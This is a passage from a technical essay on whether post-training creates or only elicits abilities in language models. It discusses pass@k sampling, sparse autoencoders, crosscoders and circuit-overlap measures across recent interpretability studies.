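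Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers sample answers. They often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 - (1 - *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.5%, a model appears unable to do the task on pass@1, where it scores 0.5%, but almost always able to on pass@1024, where it scores 99.4%.

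According to *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), Yue and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models beat their base models when each gets a few attempts, but that the base models close much of the gap when both get many. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked internal features through reinforcement learning and found that a small mathematics model, given up to 64 attempts, could solve all 29 problems that training seemed to have taught it before that training began. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du changed only the sampling method, and base models matched tuned ones on single answers.

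The tuned model can also do worse in this comparison. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that on agentic tasks, where a model acts over several steps, further training made success more consistent but reduced the range of problems the model could solve at all. The ability therefore improved as measured by pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, but declined when the model was given enough attempts.

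A high pass@*k* doesn't prove that the base model had a working procedure, since it may have guessed. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) gives this warning for tasks with few possible answers. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question gives a pass@16 of 99%.

The base model does not always catch up with the trained one. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* cites reports that prolonged reinforcement learning solves tasks on which the base model fails even after many attempts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making accessible behaviour more likely from expanding what is accessible, which can help make the dispute more exact. Behaviour is accessible if the model can practically produce it within a finite budget, so any verdict depends on the budget chosen.

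### Steps the base model had never seen

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, looked for new procedures in a setting where they knew everything the base model had seen. Their task uses an artificial grammar in which each of 20 letters can expand into one or more longer strings. In one version of the grammar, *nd* contracts to *q*, *iq* to *s* and *qs* to *a*. To reduce *ndiq* to a single letter, a solver can write *qiq*, then *qs*, then *a*.

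They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on chains of such single steps, both expansions and contractions. They then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. An answer earned a reward if it had the right format and ended in the target letter, even if the steps in between were invalid.

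Each attempt could use at most 256 tokens, enough to solve difficulty 1 problems one step at a time. Each further level adds one step, so a model can solve those problems only by shortening its solution. The test had 16 problems at each of five levels, and reinforcement learning used only the first three levels.

| difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model, pass@1024 | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

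The tuned model reliably solved problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts. The base model made 32,768 attempts in total on the 32 problems at levels 4 and 5, and all of them failed. If its chance of success were the same on every attempt, that chance would be below about 1 in 10,000.

Because the grammar was known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could also check every step. Early in reinforcement learning, successful answers consisted mostly of ordinary contractions. From around iteration 5,000, the model increasingly used valid shortcuts that combine several contractions, such as going from *qiq* straight to *a*, and by about iteration 12,500 these outnumbered the ordinary steps. Later it also began to contract separate parts of a string at once, for example going from *ndiq* to *qs*. Neither the shortcuts nor these simultaneous contractions had appeared in pretraining.

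Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method that discards failed answers and trains on the successful ones. The simpler method also led the model to skip steps, but many of its shortcuts broke the rules of the grammar. When an answer succeeds by luck despite an invalid step, this method trains the model to reproduce that step, whereas GRPO also makes patterns that are common in the failures less likely.

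The shortcuts depended on the base model. When pretraining contained few runs of consecutive contractions, reinforcement learning didn't reliably produce the shortcuts. A control with more contractions overall, but still few in a row, did little better. The base model needed pretraining on sustained reduction before reinforcement learning could compress it.

In a second experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba, to simplify Boolean circuits. They started from a checkpoint fine-tuned to remove one logic gate at a time, then applied reinforcement learning. The test had 40 circuits at each of four levels, all too long to solve in single steps. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four levels within 16 attempts, while the checkpoint rarely solved any in 1,024. Every circuit the reinforcement-trained model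 solved involved at least one valid shortcut. It had never needed one of these shortcuts in training, yet applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits. It never applied another, structurally different shortcut, although 11 circuits allowed it. The new operations were therefore more than memorised strings, but they did not extend to every kind of simplification.

### Two words' worth of difference

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found much less that was new in models tuned on mathematics. They fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it continue. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, these were a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". For Qwen3-14B they were "Alright" and a comma. They chose the openings after which sampled answers agreed most often, without using any correct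 answers.

| 500 MATH problems, pass@1 | base model | base model, opening fixed | tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 42% | 78% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 87% | 87% |

Olmo's gap was also small with repeated sampling and no fixed opening. At pass@16 the base model reached 94.0% and the tuned model 97.6%.

To locate the change, Wang, Dravid and colleagues had each version of Olmo continue openings written by the other. The base model scored 77.7% after openings from the tuned model, slightly above the tuned model's own 75.1%. The tuned model scored only 43.7% after openings from the base model, which scored 41.7% by itself. Given identical text, the two models' next-token probabilities differed most in the first two positions and largely agreed after that. Editing a single weight matrix in the base model's last layer to make the preferred opening more likely produced about the same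 gain without any reinforcement learning.

This resembles the *s* = 0.3 network in reverse. The base model could already carry out the reasoning but seldom produced the opening that triggered it, and in these tests reinforcement learning mainly raised the probability of that opening. In the paper's own training runs, the probability rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen. The trained model therefore behaves very differently from the base model when both start from the prompt, but mostly the same when both continue the same text.

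Scores also depend on the prompt. A larger tuned Olmo model scored 89.7% under the prompt used in its training, against 69.8% for its base model. Under a different mathematics prompt it scored 54.3%, against 46.0% for the base, and fixing the opening raised its score to 92.4%. A researcher who tried only the second prompt would have concluded that training had achieved little.

Olmo's reasoning ability probably came from its earlier training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the last part of that data. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced the word with "Chicken" throughout and repeated a shortened version of that stage, starting an answer with "Chicken" became almost as good a cue as "Okay", scoring 37.2% against 38.3%. Without the replacement, "Chicken" had scored 2.4%.

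Fixed openings don't recover all the gains from tuning. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems, Olmo's base model rose from 12.0% to 23.3% with a fixed opening, while the tuned model reached 35.2%. None of the openings tested helped Llama-3.1-8B. The experiments also applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, so a longer series of training stages may add abilities that no opening would reveal.

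The two studies are compatible because their base models had different preparation. Olmo had read long worked solutions before reinforcement learning began, so the procedure was largely available and needed a trigger. The grammar model had practised only single steps, and reinforcement learning combined them into shortcuts that the model could not previously produce within the limit.

That second verdict depends partly on the 256-token limit. With more tokens, the base model might sometimes finish a hard problem one step at a time, though it solved only 62.5% of the easiest problems even in 1,024 attempts. Its final answer would then match the tuned model's, and only the intermediate steps would show that the two had used different procedures.

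## Sameness as matching feature directions

Two models can give the same answer through different computations, so a researcher may want to compare their internal representations. Under the direction criterion, a circuit survives if the tuned model has matching versions of the feature directions that the circuit uses.

A feature direction is a list of numbers, one for each entry of the residual stream's vector. We measure how strongly a feature is present at a token by multiplying the direction and the stream's vector entry by entry and adding up the products. This sum is called the projection, and a neuron whose incoming weights equal the direction would receive it as input. The components that write along a direction and those that read from it can all change during training while the direction stays the same.

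Researchers apply the criterion in three ways. They can find a feature's direction separately in each model and take the cosine between the two directions. They can build one dictionary, a long list of directions, and use it to describe both models' activations. Or they can train a crosscoder, a dictionary learned jointly from both models that holds two versions of every direction, one for each model.

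The cosine is the simplest of these, but it needs a cut-off, and no particular value marks the point where two directions stop being the same. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, the typical cosine between two of them is about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore far above chance, yet the directions are 60 degrees apart.

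### One dictionary for both models

A stream of about a thousand numbers seems to hold far more than a thousand features, each active on only a few inputs. Researchers usually separate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from its dictionary.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0.8, 0.6). Given the activation (3, 4), the SAE's encoder projects it onto each direction, giving 3 for A, 5 for B and 4.8 for C. It then sets every value below a threshold, here 4.9, to zero, so only B stays active. The decoder multiplies each active value by its direction and adds the results. Here that gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the original activation.

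Training adjusts the directions to make reconstructions accurate while keeping few latents active at once. Researchers then label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. To compare two models, they run the same text through both and pass each model's activations through the same frozen SAE. Two separately trained SAEs would be harder to compare because the order of latents in each is arbitrary.

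Suppose fine-tuning changes the activation from (3, 4) to (4, 3). The projections become 4, 4.8 and 5, so B falls below the threshold and C rises above it. The two activations have a cosine of 0.96, but the two lists of latents, (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), have a cosine of 0.

### Stable activations and changing latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a milder version of this gap in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The paper's "base" is the instruction-tuned version. Chopra gave separate copies further supervised training on four tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for tool calling. The SAE had 262,144 latents and came from a public collection trained on the starting model. These were the average cosines between the starting and fine-tuned models at layer 22 of 26:

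| task | activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| school mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| handling harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The gap was smaller in earlier layers. On the sentence task at layer 7, the cosine similarity was 0.996 for the activations and 0.874 for the latents.

Chopra concludes that the stable activations mask a substantial change in meaning. The activation cosine probably does understate the change, because activations often share a large constant part that raises the cosine between any two of them, and the SAE subtracts a constant vector before encoding. But the latent cosine can overstate the change, because a small movement across a threshold turns a latent on or off. Whether the switch from B to C matters depends on which later components read the stream.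 A later neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) would receive 7 before and after the switch, while one with weights (1, -1) would receive -1 before and 1 after.

Chopra also counted "flips", meaning latents that switch between active and inactive. To find them, Chopra identified the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, then nudged 500 of the starting model's activations along each direction and recorded which latents switched. For directions that caused unusually many switches, Chopra kept the ten latents that switched most often. This method doesn't compare the two models' latents one by one.

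The paper reports that latents for computer code made up 40% of the flipped latents at layer 22 on the sentence task (4 of 10) and 25% on mathematics (5 of 20), although neither task involves programming. Another language model labelled the latents. Chopra also concludes that safety training disrupts early layers more than other training does, because it flipped 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. With ten latents per direction, those totals mean only that three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines in the table are much stronger evidence of change than the flips.

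### A fixed dictionary during reinforcement learning

An SAE trained only on the starting model has no latent for a direction that appears during further training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* avoids this by training one SAE on activations pooled from 13 checkpoints, from the starting model to step 600 of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so the starting model was already instruction-tuned. The SAE had 12,288 latents, with exactly 32 active at a time.

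The method measures drift, the change in a latent's average activation between the first checkpoint and the last. Only about ten latents drifted substantially, and the largest drift rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. The latents that became more active mostly responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of mathematical notation. The latents that became less active included those for the people, objects and units in a problem.

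To test whether these latents affected behaviour, the researchers steered the starting model by adding the strengthened directions at layer 27.

| | starting model | with steering | after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| correct in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| in the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The gain came mainly from putting answers where the automatic grader could find them. The number of answers that were correct regardless of format changed so little that the difference could be noise. The paper's headline claim, that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, refers to these formatting features.

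A separate set of latents mattered for arithmetic. Removing them from the tuned model lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting latents changed it by less than one percentage point. But holding the arithmetic latents at a high value in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, less than a fifth of the roughly 34-point gain from reinforcement learning.

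The arithmetic latents stayed active throughout an answer in the tuned model but faded as the answer went on in the starting model. Both models had the directions available, so they probably differ in the earlier computations that keep the latents active. Adding a fixed amount along the directions can't replace those computations, because the right values depend on the problem and the step the model has reached.

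The result is consistent with the paper's sampling test, even though a related model in that test, given enough attempts, solved every problem that reinforcement learning seemed to have taught it. Its average success rate on those problems was already 23.5% on a single attempt. A model can do well at sampling and still fail the steering test, because sampling shows only that it sometimes completes the whole computation unaided, while steering measures whether supplying one part is enough to make it do so reliably.

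The fixed dictionary cannot show that a feature kept its direction, because it assigns each latent the same direction at every checkpoint. If a feature's direction rotated during training, one latent would weaken and another might strengthen, much as B gave way to C. The SAE also left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained. When the researchers trained other kinds of SAE on the same activations, the most strengthened directions matched only loosely. The typical best-match cosine among the sparse kinds was about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions, and matches between sparse and dense kinds were close to random. Formatting features strengthened in every kind of SAE. The removal tests gave clear results only in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and were inconclusive in two larger ones.

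### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024. In the version relevant here, a researcher runs the same text through the base and tuned models and collects both activations at one layer. A single encoder takes the pair and produces one list of latent activations, *f*1, *f*2 and so on. Two decoders then use this list to reconstruct the activations:

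base activation ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ · **d**ⱼ(base) + constant

tuned activation ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ · **d**ⱼ(tuned) + constant

Each latent therefore has one activation but two directions. Training reduces the reconstruction error for both models while limiting how many latents are active.

The lengths of the two directions indicate how much each model uses a latent. Researchers summarise them as Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖**d**(tuned)‖ - ‖**d**(base)‖) / the larger of the two lengths). If the lengths are equal, Δ is 0.5. Δ is 1 when the base direction has length 0, so that the latent appears to exist only in the tuned model, and 0 when the latent appears to exist only in the base model.

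In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied this to Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version. They trained a crosscoder on the middle layer with the standard L1 loss and found 3,176 latents with a Δ of at least 0.9. They showed that the loss itself had produced many of these latents, which earlier work would have suggested were concepts introduced by chat-tuning.

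### Why many "new" features were not new

The L1 loss penalizes each active latent by its activation multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. This penalty can create a seemingly new latent in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a feature's base direction to zero even though the base model has a weaker version of the feature. Suppose a feature has strength 2 in the base model and 5 in the tuned one, and its latent has an activation of 1. If the base direction has length *b*, the squared error is (2 - *b*)² and the penalty is λ*b*, where λ is the penalty's weight. Their sum is smallest at *b* = 2 - λ/2. With λ = 4, the base direction has length 0 and the tuned direction has length 5 - 2 = 3. Δ is then 1, although the base model has the feature at 40% of the tuned model's strength.

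The other is latent decoupling, in which different latents represent the same feature in the two models. Suppose the feature's strength is 3 in each model. One shared latent, with a direction of length 3 for each model, has a penalty of 6. Two latents that always fire together, each with a direction of length 3 for one model and length 0 for the other, also have a total penalty of 6. Because the loss is the same either way, training may produce the pair, and a researcher would then count one feature as new and another as lost. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, with the two latents' directions pointing exactly the same way.

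To detect these cases, they calculated the scale at which each seemingly chat-only latent best fit the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model. The base model's scale divided by the chat model's is near 0 if only the chat model has the feature and near 1 if both have it equally. In the shrinkage example it would be 2/5, or 0.4. They also calculated separate ratios for the part of the activations that the crosscoder missed, where shrunken features should appear, and the part it reconstructed, where decoupled features should appear. By these tests, most of the 3,176 latents were not specific to the chat model.

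Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents in each batch of texts. This rule does not penalize direction length, so training does not push a weak base direction to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because the split uses up two of the limited places instead of one. This crosscoder had fewer latents with a Δ near 1, but most of them were specific to the chat model. Among its 3,176 latents with the highest Δ, more passed the tests than in the L1 crosscoder, however strict the cut-off.

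They also checked whether the latents affected behaviour by adding sets of them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the output probabilities were from the chat model's own. For the first few tokens of a response, the top half of the BatchTopK latents by Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by the ratios instead of Δ identified ones that worked almost as well as those from BatchTopK.

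Both crosscoders captured about the same amount of the difference between the models. All latents together closed 78% of the gap for the first few tokens and 59% over whole responses. The loss rule therefore mainly changed how the crosscoder divided the difference among latents, and so which features a researcher would call new. The genuine chat-only latents had clear meanings, such as harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's feelings. About 40% fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

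Minder and colleagues acknowledge that, even with better training, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned direction from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Suppose the base model has a direction for danger that is active on news stories, and tuning makes it active on users' requests as well. Only the tuned model activates the direction on those requests, so the crosscoder could give it a chat-only latent. A researcher has to search the base model to find out whether the direction was already there.

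### A backtracking direction in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for such a direction behind backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Their base model was Llama-3.1-8B, and their tuned model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training the Llama model on reasoning written by its own larger model, R1. The tuned model often backtracks, typically with a word such as "Wait".

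They generated 300 answers with the tuned model and used GPT-4o to find where the answers backtracked. They then ran these answers through both models and recorded the activations at layer 10 of 32. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over the whole set from the average shortly before a backtrack to get a vector. The best positions were 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, so the vector can't simply reflect the word "Wait".

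The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, or an angle of 42 degrees, so they were far from identical but much closer than chance would explain. Ward and colleagues then steered each model with each vector as it generated text. They measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", after checking this measure against human judges and GPT-4o.

| vector taken from | effect on base model | effect on tuned model |
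|---|---|---|
| base model | no backtracking | more backtracking |
| tuned model | no backtracking | more backtracking |

In the tuned model, the base model's vector worked about as well for steering as the tuned model's own, although a researcher who required a cosine of 0.9 would have called them different directions. Neither vector produced backtracking in the base model. Ward and colleagues concluded that training had repurposed a direction the base model already had.

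They tested several simpler explanations. Adding the average activation, amplifying the existing activation, or steering with vectors for other kinds of reasoning step had much less effect in the tuned model. Random noise increased backtracking somewhat, and they did not explain why. They also projected the vectors onto the model's vocabulary, much as Lee and colleagues did with the toxic vectors in GPT-2 medium. The base model's layer 10 vector did not raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering.

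Ward and colleagues found the direction active across many kinds of text, and the tuned model sometimes backtracked without it or failed to backtrack when it was present. They suggest that it is one of several cues the model combines. They studied a single pair of models and call their result an existence proof.

The word count also can't show how completely the base model lacks the behaviour, because a model that changed course without saying "wait" or "hmm" would score zero. Still, the missing effect is consistent with Wang, Dravid and colleagues' finding that no fixed opening they tried improved Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics, which suggests this base model had no existing reasoning routine that a cue could trigger.

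### A second reader in the threshold network

We can reproduce the pattern by giving the threshold network a second output, *v* = *g*·*y*, alongside its usual output *r*·*y*. In the base version *g* is 0, so *v* is always 0. Further training raises *g* to 1 and changes nothing else. We steer the network by adding 2 to *y* during the run.

| input | usual output, both versions | *v* in base | *v* in tuned |
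|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *x* = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x* = 0.5, with 2 added to *y* | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The quantity *y* means the same thing in both versions. If the network wrote *y* along a direction in a larger stream, the cosine between the base and tuned directions would be 1. But the same push on *y* changes the second output only after training, because only the tuned version has a component that uses *y* for that output.

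The threshold circuit survived by the direction criterion, and that seems right for the part that computes *y*. But the circuit that produces *v* exists only in the tuned network, where it reuses the old steps and adds one new weight. The claim that "the backtracking mechanism was already in the base model" doesn't distinguish between the two. The evidence from Ward and colleagues supports the claim that the base model already had a representation, and it suggests that the link from that representation to the behaviour was missing or very weak.

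A missing link and a very weak one are hard to tell apart from a network's behavior. If *g* were 0.05 in the base network, steering would raise *v* by only 0.1. In a language model, such a small push might make "Wait" slightly more probable, but never enough for it to be chosen. Training would then have strengthened an existing link rather than created one. Ward and colleagues did not locate the components that read the direction, so their experiment cannot show which happened.

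The threshold network is also simpler than Llama because we know that *y* already controls the usual output in the base version. Nobody knows what Llama-3.1-8B uses its direction for. Ward and colleagues conjecture that it stands for some more abstract concept, which the two models use differently.

### When circuits read different versions of a feature

Circuits can also differ even when the directions they read match. Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment about a model that represents a thousand animals using 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. The direction for "elephant" is then a particular mixture of these attributes. One circuit reads this mixture and retrieves the information that elephants are afraid of mice.

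Suppose a developer now trains the model on how many points each animal's name is worth in Scrabble, and the model adds an attribute for high scores. Circuits formed during this training recognise elephants by the old mixture plus a little of the new attribute. The circuit for fear of mice still reads the old mixture, because the training data contain nothing about fear that would change it.

If the old mixture has length 1 and the new attribute has a weight of 0.14, about the typical size of the other 50 weights, the cosine between the old and new elephant directions is 0.99. Almost any cut-off would therefore count them as the same. A dictionary would probably assign one latent to both, and the latent's label would still be "elephant".

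The circuits can nevertheless respond differently to the same text. If a passage about Scrabble drives the new attribute to 10 and has nothing to do with elephants, the old circuit receives 0 and the new ones receive 1.4. That is more than the roughly 1 they receive from an actual mention of an elephant, so only the new circuits would respond as if the passage mentioned one.

One participant in the debate thought this showed a weakness of models that represent animals entirely by their attributes. If a model had a separate direction for "elephant", independent of elephants' attributes, old and new circuits could both read that direction. The reply was that a separate direction can move too. Training might shift it slightly to reduce interference with newly learned features, and the new circuits would read the shifted version while old ones kept reading the original.

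The reply seems right, which makes the problem more general than the original example. The problem's frequency in real models is unknown. A sufficiently precise tool would show two related directions instead of one, but a researcher who starts from a dictionary label has no reason to look for the second. The researcher would see the difference only by comparing the incoming weights of the components that read the feature.

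## Sameness as overlap of parts and connections

Matching feature directions in two models does not show which components write and read them. The overlap criterion compares the components themselves. A researcher runs circuit discovery on the base model and again on the tuned model, and counts the circuit as surviving if both runs return mostly the same components. Because tuning never renumbers components, the two lists can be compared directly.

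The parts can be nodes (heads and MLPs) or edges (connections from one component's output to a later component's input). The threshold network has four nodes (the signal *a*, the units *h1* and *h2*, and the output) and four edges, from the signal to each unit and from each unit to the output.

Parts can do different jobs after training even if discovery finds the same nodes and edges. If the two units swap roles, discovery on a mix of positive and negative numbers still returns the same circuit, although *h1* now handles the numbers that are too low. Under this criterion, a circuit can also count as lost when its weights show no loss. In the *s* = 0.3 version, discovery on small numbers would find no circuit, because switching off either unit changes nothing.

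### Retention and Jaccard similarity

Researchers measure overlap in two ways. Let B be the set of parts in the base model's circuit and T the set of parts in the tuned model's circuit.

retention = (parts in both B and T) / (parts in B)

Jaccard similarity = (parts in both B and T) / (parts in B, T or both)

Suppose a base circuit of 72 heads sits entirely inside a tuned circuit of 175, the sizes Prakash and colleagues found for tracking objects in boxes. Retention is then 72/72, or 100%, and Jaccard similarity is 72/175, or 41%. Retention measures how much of the old circuit is still there. Jaccard similarity also counts the 103 added heads as mismatches, so it measures how closely the two circuits match in size and makeup.

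Retention and Jaccard similarity can differ even when the circuits are equally large. If each circuit has 100 parts and they share 80, retention is 80% and Jaccard similarity is 80/120, or 67%. In the comparison of capital-city neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, the two sets of 200 neurons shared 29, so retention was 14.5% and Jaccard similarity was 7.8%.

A tuned circuit containing every component in the model would have 100% retention, so we need to compare retention with what a random set would give. If the tuned circuit has *n* of the model's *N* components, a random set of that size would contain on average *n*/*N* of the base circuit. Llama-3.2-1B has more than 100,000 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 200 would usually share none, and even 29 shared neurons is far above chance. For circuits that include half of a model's heads, chance alone gives an average retention of 50%.

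### Edges and nodes when models learn arithmetic

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, tracked both the parts of circuits and the connections between them through fine-tuning. They chose five arithmetic tasks that the base models did badly: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. They trained Pythia-1.4B on all five, mostly with LoRA, and compared it with GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B on addition and subtraction. Pythia's accuracy on sequences rose from 15.7% to 92.7% with the largest LoRA corrections.

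At the start of fine-tuning and at ten later checkpoints, Wang, Hu and colleagues ran EAP-IG, a discovery method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and kept the highest-scoring 5% of edges. They counted the nodes and edges that changed between consecutive checkpoints, divided each count by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged over the steps. In the three tasks they discuss most fully, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes in the two larger models, and when training updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. They concluded that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing the connections between components.

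This change rate doesn't determine retention or Jaccard similarity. Suppose a circuit has 100 edges, and at each of ten steps five leave and five others join, a change rate of 10%. If the same edges keep swapping in and out, the final circuit is identical to the first. If every edge that leaves is from the original circuit and never returns, retention is 50% and Jaccard similarity is 33%.

The gap between edge overlap and node overlap arises largely because there are many more edges than nodes. Pythia-1.4B has 408 components (24 layers, each with 16 heads and an MLP). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 80,581 edges for the same architecture. There are so many because a component can read from every component in earlier layers. Keeping 5% of them leaves about 4,000 edges. Each edge has two ends, so a component would have about 20 edges if they were spread evenly.

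This method also doesn't score nodes independently. A component belongs to the circuit if the selected edges run through it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) explains that taking the top-scoring edges often leaves components with no incoming or no outgoing edges, which the discovery procedure then prunes.

If 10% of the edges change at random, a component with ten incoming and ten outgoing edges leaves the circuit only if it loses all ten on one side, which has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. A component with a single incoming edge has a 10% chance of leaving. Random change would therefore affect a larger share of edges than of components, and in an evenly connected circuit the ratio between the two shares would be far greater than three. A ratio of two or three suggests that many components depend on only one or two edges. If 40% of components depended on a single edge and the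 rest had many, losing 10% of the edges would remove 4% of components, a ratio of 2.5.

So the ratio alone can't show that training kept the components and rewired them, since a discovery method that returned partly random edges each time could produce the same ratio. A separate experiment gives evidence that the edge changes were not all noise. Wang, Hu and colleagues repeated the training with larger LoRA corrections in the five layers where edges had changed most. On sequences the model reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they enlarged the corrections in five random layers. The advantage was about 5 percentage points on addition and subtraction up to 300, and half a point on multiplication and division.

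It is also unclear what ability the old circuit represented. Before training, Pythia answered only 9.9% of additions and subtractions up to 500 correctly, yet its circuit for that task had a faithfulness above 70%. Faithfulness here measures how closely the circuit matches the full model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Replacing edges in such a circuit may improve a poor procedure rather than remove a good one.

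The level of detail also matters when testing circuits. Some researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including those left out during discovery. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised a circuit's measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. A list of components can therefore look like an adequate description of a circuit because the test has restored most of the connections.

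### Supervised and reinforcement learning compared

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) used retention to test whether reinforcement learning preserves more of the circuit than supervised fine-tuning does. Earlier studies had found that reinforcement learning does less damage to a model's existing abilities. The "base" model in this study was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned and has 576 attention heads. The researchers trained it on science questions with supervised examples, then refined the result with reinforcement learning.

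To find a circuit, they ran the model on a chemistry question and replaced part of each head's activation with its activation on an altered question, such as one about a different molecule. A mask value between 0 and 1 set how much of each head's activation to replace. They adjusted these values to make a chosen target answer more probable while keeping the sum of the values small. The heads that kept high values formed the circuit.

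They ran this procedure separately on each model. The base circuit had 297 heads. We can calculate the Jaccard similarities and chance levels below from the sizes and retention figures they report.

| | supervised | reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| heads in the circuit | 265 | 296 |
| base heads kept | 52% | 68% |
| base heads a random set would keep | 46% | 51% |
| Jaccard similarity with base | 38% | 52% |
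| Jaccard similarity of a random set | 32% | 35% |

The 52% retention after supervised training is only slightly above chance. A random set of 265 heads would have scored nearly as high, and random sets typically vary by about two percentage points around their average. The reinforcement-learning circuit is about 17 points above its own chance level, which is much stronger evidence of preservation. Its larger size accounts for about 5 of the 16 points of difference in retention between the two methods.

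Rojas Nunez and colleagues also tracked retention by epoch, or pass through the training data, in the runs that did best on the new task. Supervised training kept 63.5% of the base heads after one epoch and 59.0% after two, while reinforcement learning kept 69.8% and 72.5%. They don't explain why the final values are higher than the 52% and 68% in their main comparison. The 7-point difference for supervised training is larger than that circuit's margin over chance.

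Faithfulness differed little between the models, at 1.02 for the base circuit, 1.04 after supervised training and 1.12 after reinforcement learning. A value above 1 means the circuit scores higher than the full model, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains, which can happen when some components outside the circuit work against the right answer. But each circuit came from a search on its own model, so good scores show only that each search succeeded, not that the three searches found the same circuit.

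The reinforcement-learning model kept more of the base circuit and more of its earlier abilities than the supervised model did, but its output probabilities diverged further from the base model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues take this as a sign that output divergence is a poor guide to internal forgetting. Overlap and one version of the behaviour criterion therefore give opposite answers here about which model changed less.

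Their evidence links overlap to forgetting less directly than their argument requires. They measured forgetting on tests of common sense, factual accuracy, instruction following and programming, but found the circuits using chemistry questions. Their overlap figures therefore describe the circuit for the new task, and they did not identify separate circuits for the abilities they tested for forgetting. They acknowledge that they studied only one model, a narrow set of tasks, and attention heads but not MLPs.

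Counting heads also gives each one the same weight. Rojas Nunez and colleagues checked whether training had changed the mask values of the base model's most important heads more than those of other heads. They found no clear relationship for supervised training (correlation -0.125) or reinforcement learning (0.022).

### Rerunning discovery on an unchanged model

Chance overlap is the lowest sensible baseline, because it assumes that the discovery method picks components at random. A more useful baseline is the method's noise floor, the overlap we would get by running discovery twice on the same model without training it in between.

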